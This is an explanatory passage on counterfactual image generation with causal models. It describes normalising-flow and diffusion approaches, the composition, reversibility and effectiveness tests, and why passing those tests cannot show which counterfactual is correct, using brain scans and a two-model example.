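For images, the usual approach is to learn the equations of a structural causal model. In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) used neural networks for these equations and tested the models on handwritten digits and brain scans.

Suppose the causal graph has arrows from age to brain volume, and from both to the scan. To ask what a 60-year-old's scan would look like at 80, the method takes the same three steps and ends with a new scan. The first step, recovering background factors such as the shape of this person's skull, is the hard one, because a scan has a great many pixels and the network has to run backwards from all of them. Pawlowski and colleagues used normalising flows, which are exactly reversible, and variational inference, which recovers the background factors approximately.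 (The backtracking method for digits and faces uses similar networks but changes the background factors.)

Newer work mostly replaces these networks with diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) found that steering a text-to-image model with words alone often altered the background or unrelated attributes, so it adds a component that feeds causal attributes into the model. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) aims to avoid running the generator backwards, but still passes a change in age through the structural equations before changing the picture.

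### Three tests and their limits

Nobody has a scan of the same person at 80 on the same day, so researchers test properties that any correct counterfactual must have. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) turned three of them into measurements:

- *Composition*: setting the age to its actual value should leave the image unchanged. Repeating this many times shows what damage the generator does.
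- *Reversibility*: changing the age to 80 and then back to 60 should return the original image.
- *Effectiveness*: after the change to 80, the image should look like that of an 80-year-old. A separate program, usually a trained classifier, has to judge this.

A generator that always returns the original image gets perfect scores on the first two tests, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out, so only the third can detect this failure. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves out composition because it is ill-defined for diffusion models with guidance, a technique that makes the generator follow the requested attributes more strongly. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* proposes a stricter version of composition, which tests whether different sequences of changes that end at the same values give the same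 image. It also suggests comparing changes made one at a time, such as age and then sex, with the same changes made together.

The classifier used to compute the effectiveness score can make that score unreliable. If older people in the training photographs wear glasses more often, the classifier may use glasses as evidence of age, the same problem as with the red and green bars. A generator might then score well partly by adding glasses.

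Even a perfect score on all three tests does not make a counterfactual correct. The two earlier models of a course and a test score show why. Model A had W := X + U and model B had W := X + (−1)^X · U, and they disagreed about someone who scored 0.5 without the course:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Composition: set X to 0, its actual value | 0.5 stays 0.5 | 0.5 stays 0.5 |
| Reversibility: set X to 1, then back to 0 | 0.5 → 1.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 → 0.5 |
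| Effectiveness: do the new scores look like those of people who took the course? | Yes, same distribution | Yes, same distribution |

Both models pass all the tests, although at most one of them can be right about this person. Similarly, two generators could both turn a 60-year-old's scan into a convincing scan of an 80-year-old, yet show different amounts of brain shrinkage for the same patient. Although the tests can rule out a bad generator, they can't show which of these two is right, if either is.

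Scans of the same patient taken 20 years apart would be a more direct check, if the patient's background factors had stayed much the same. But no second scan could show, for example, how the first would have looked if the patient had been heavier at birth.
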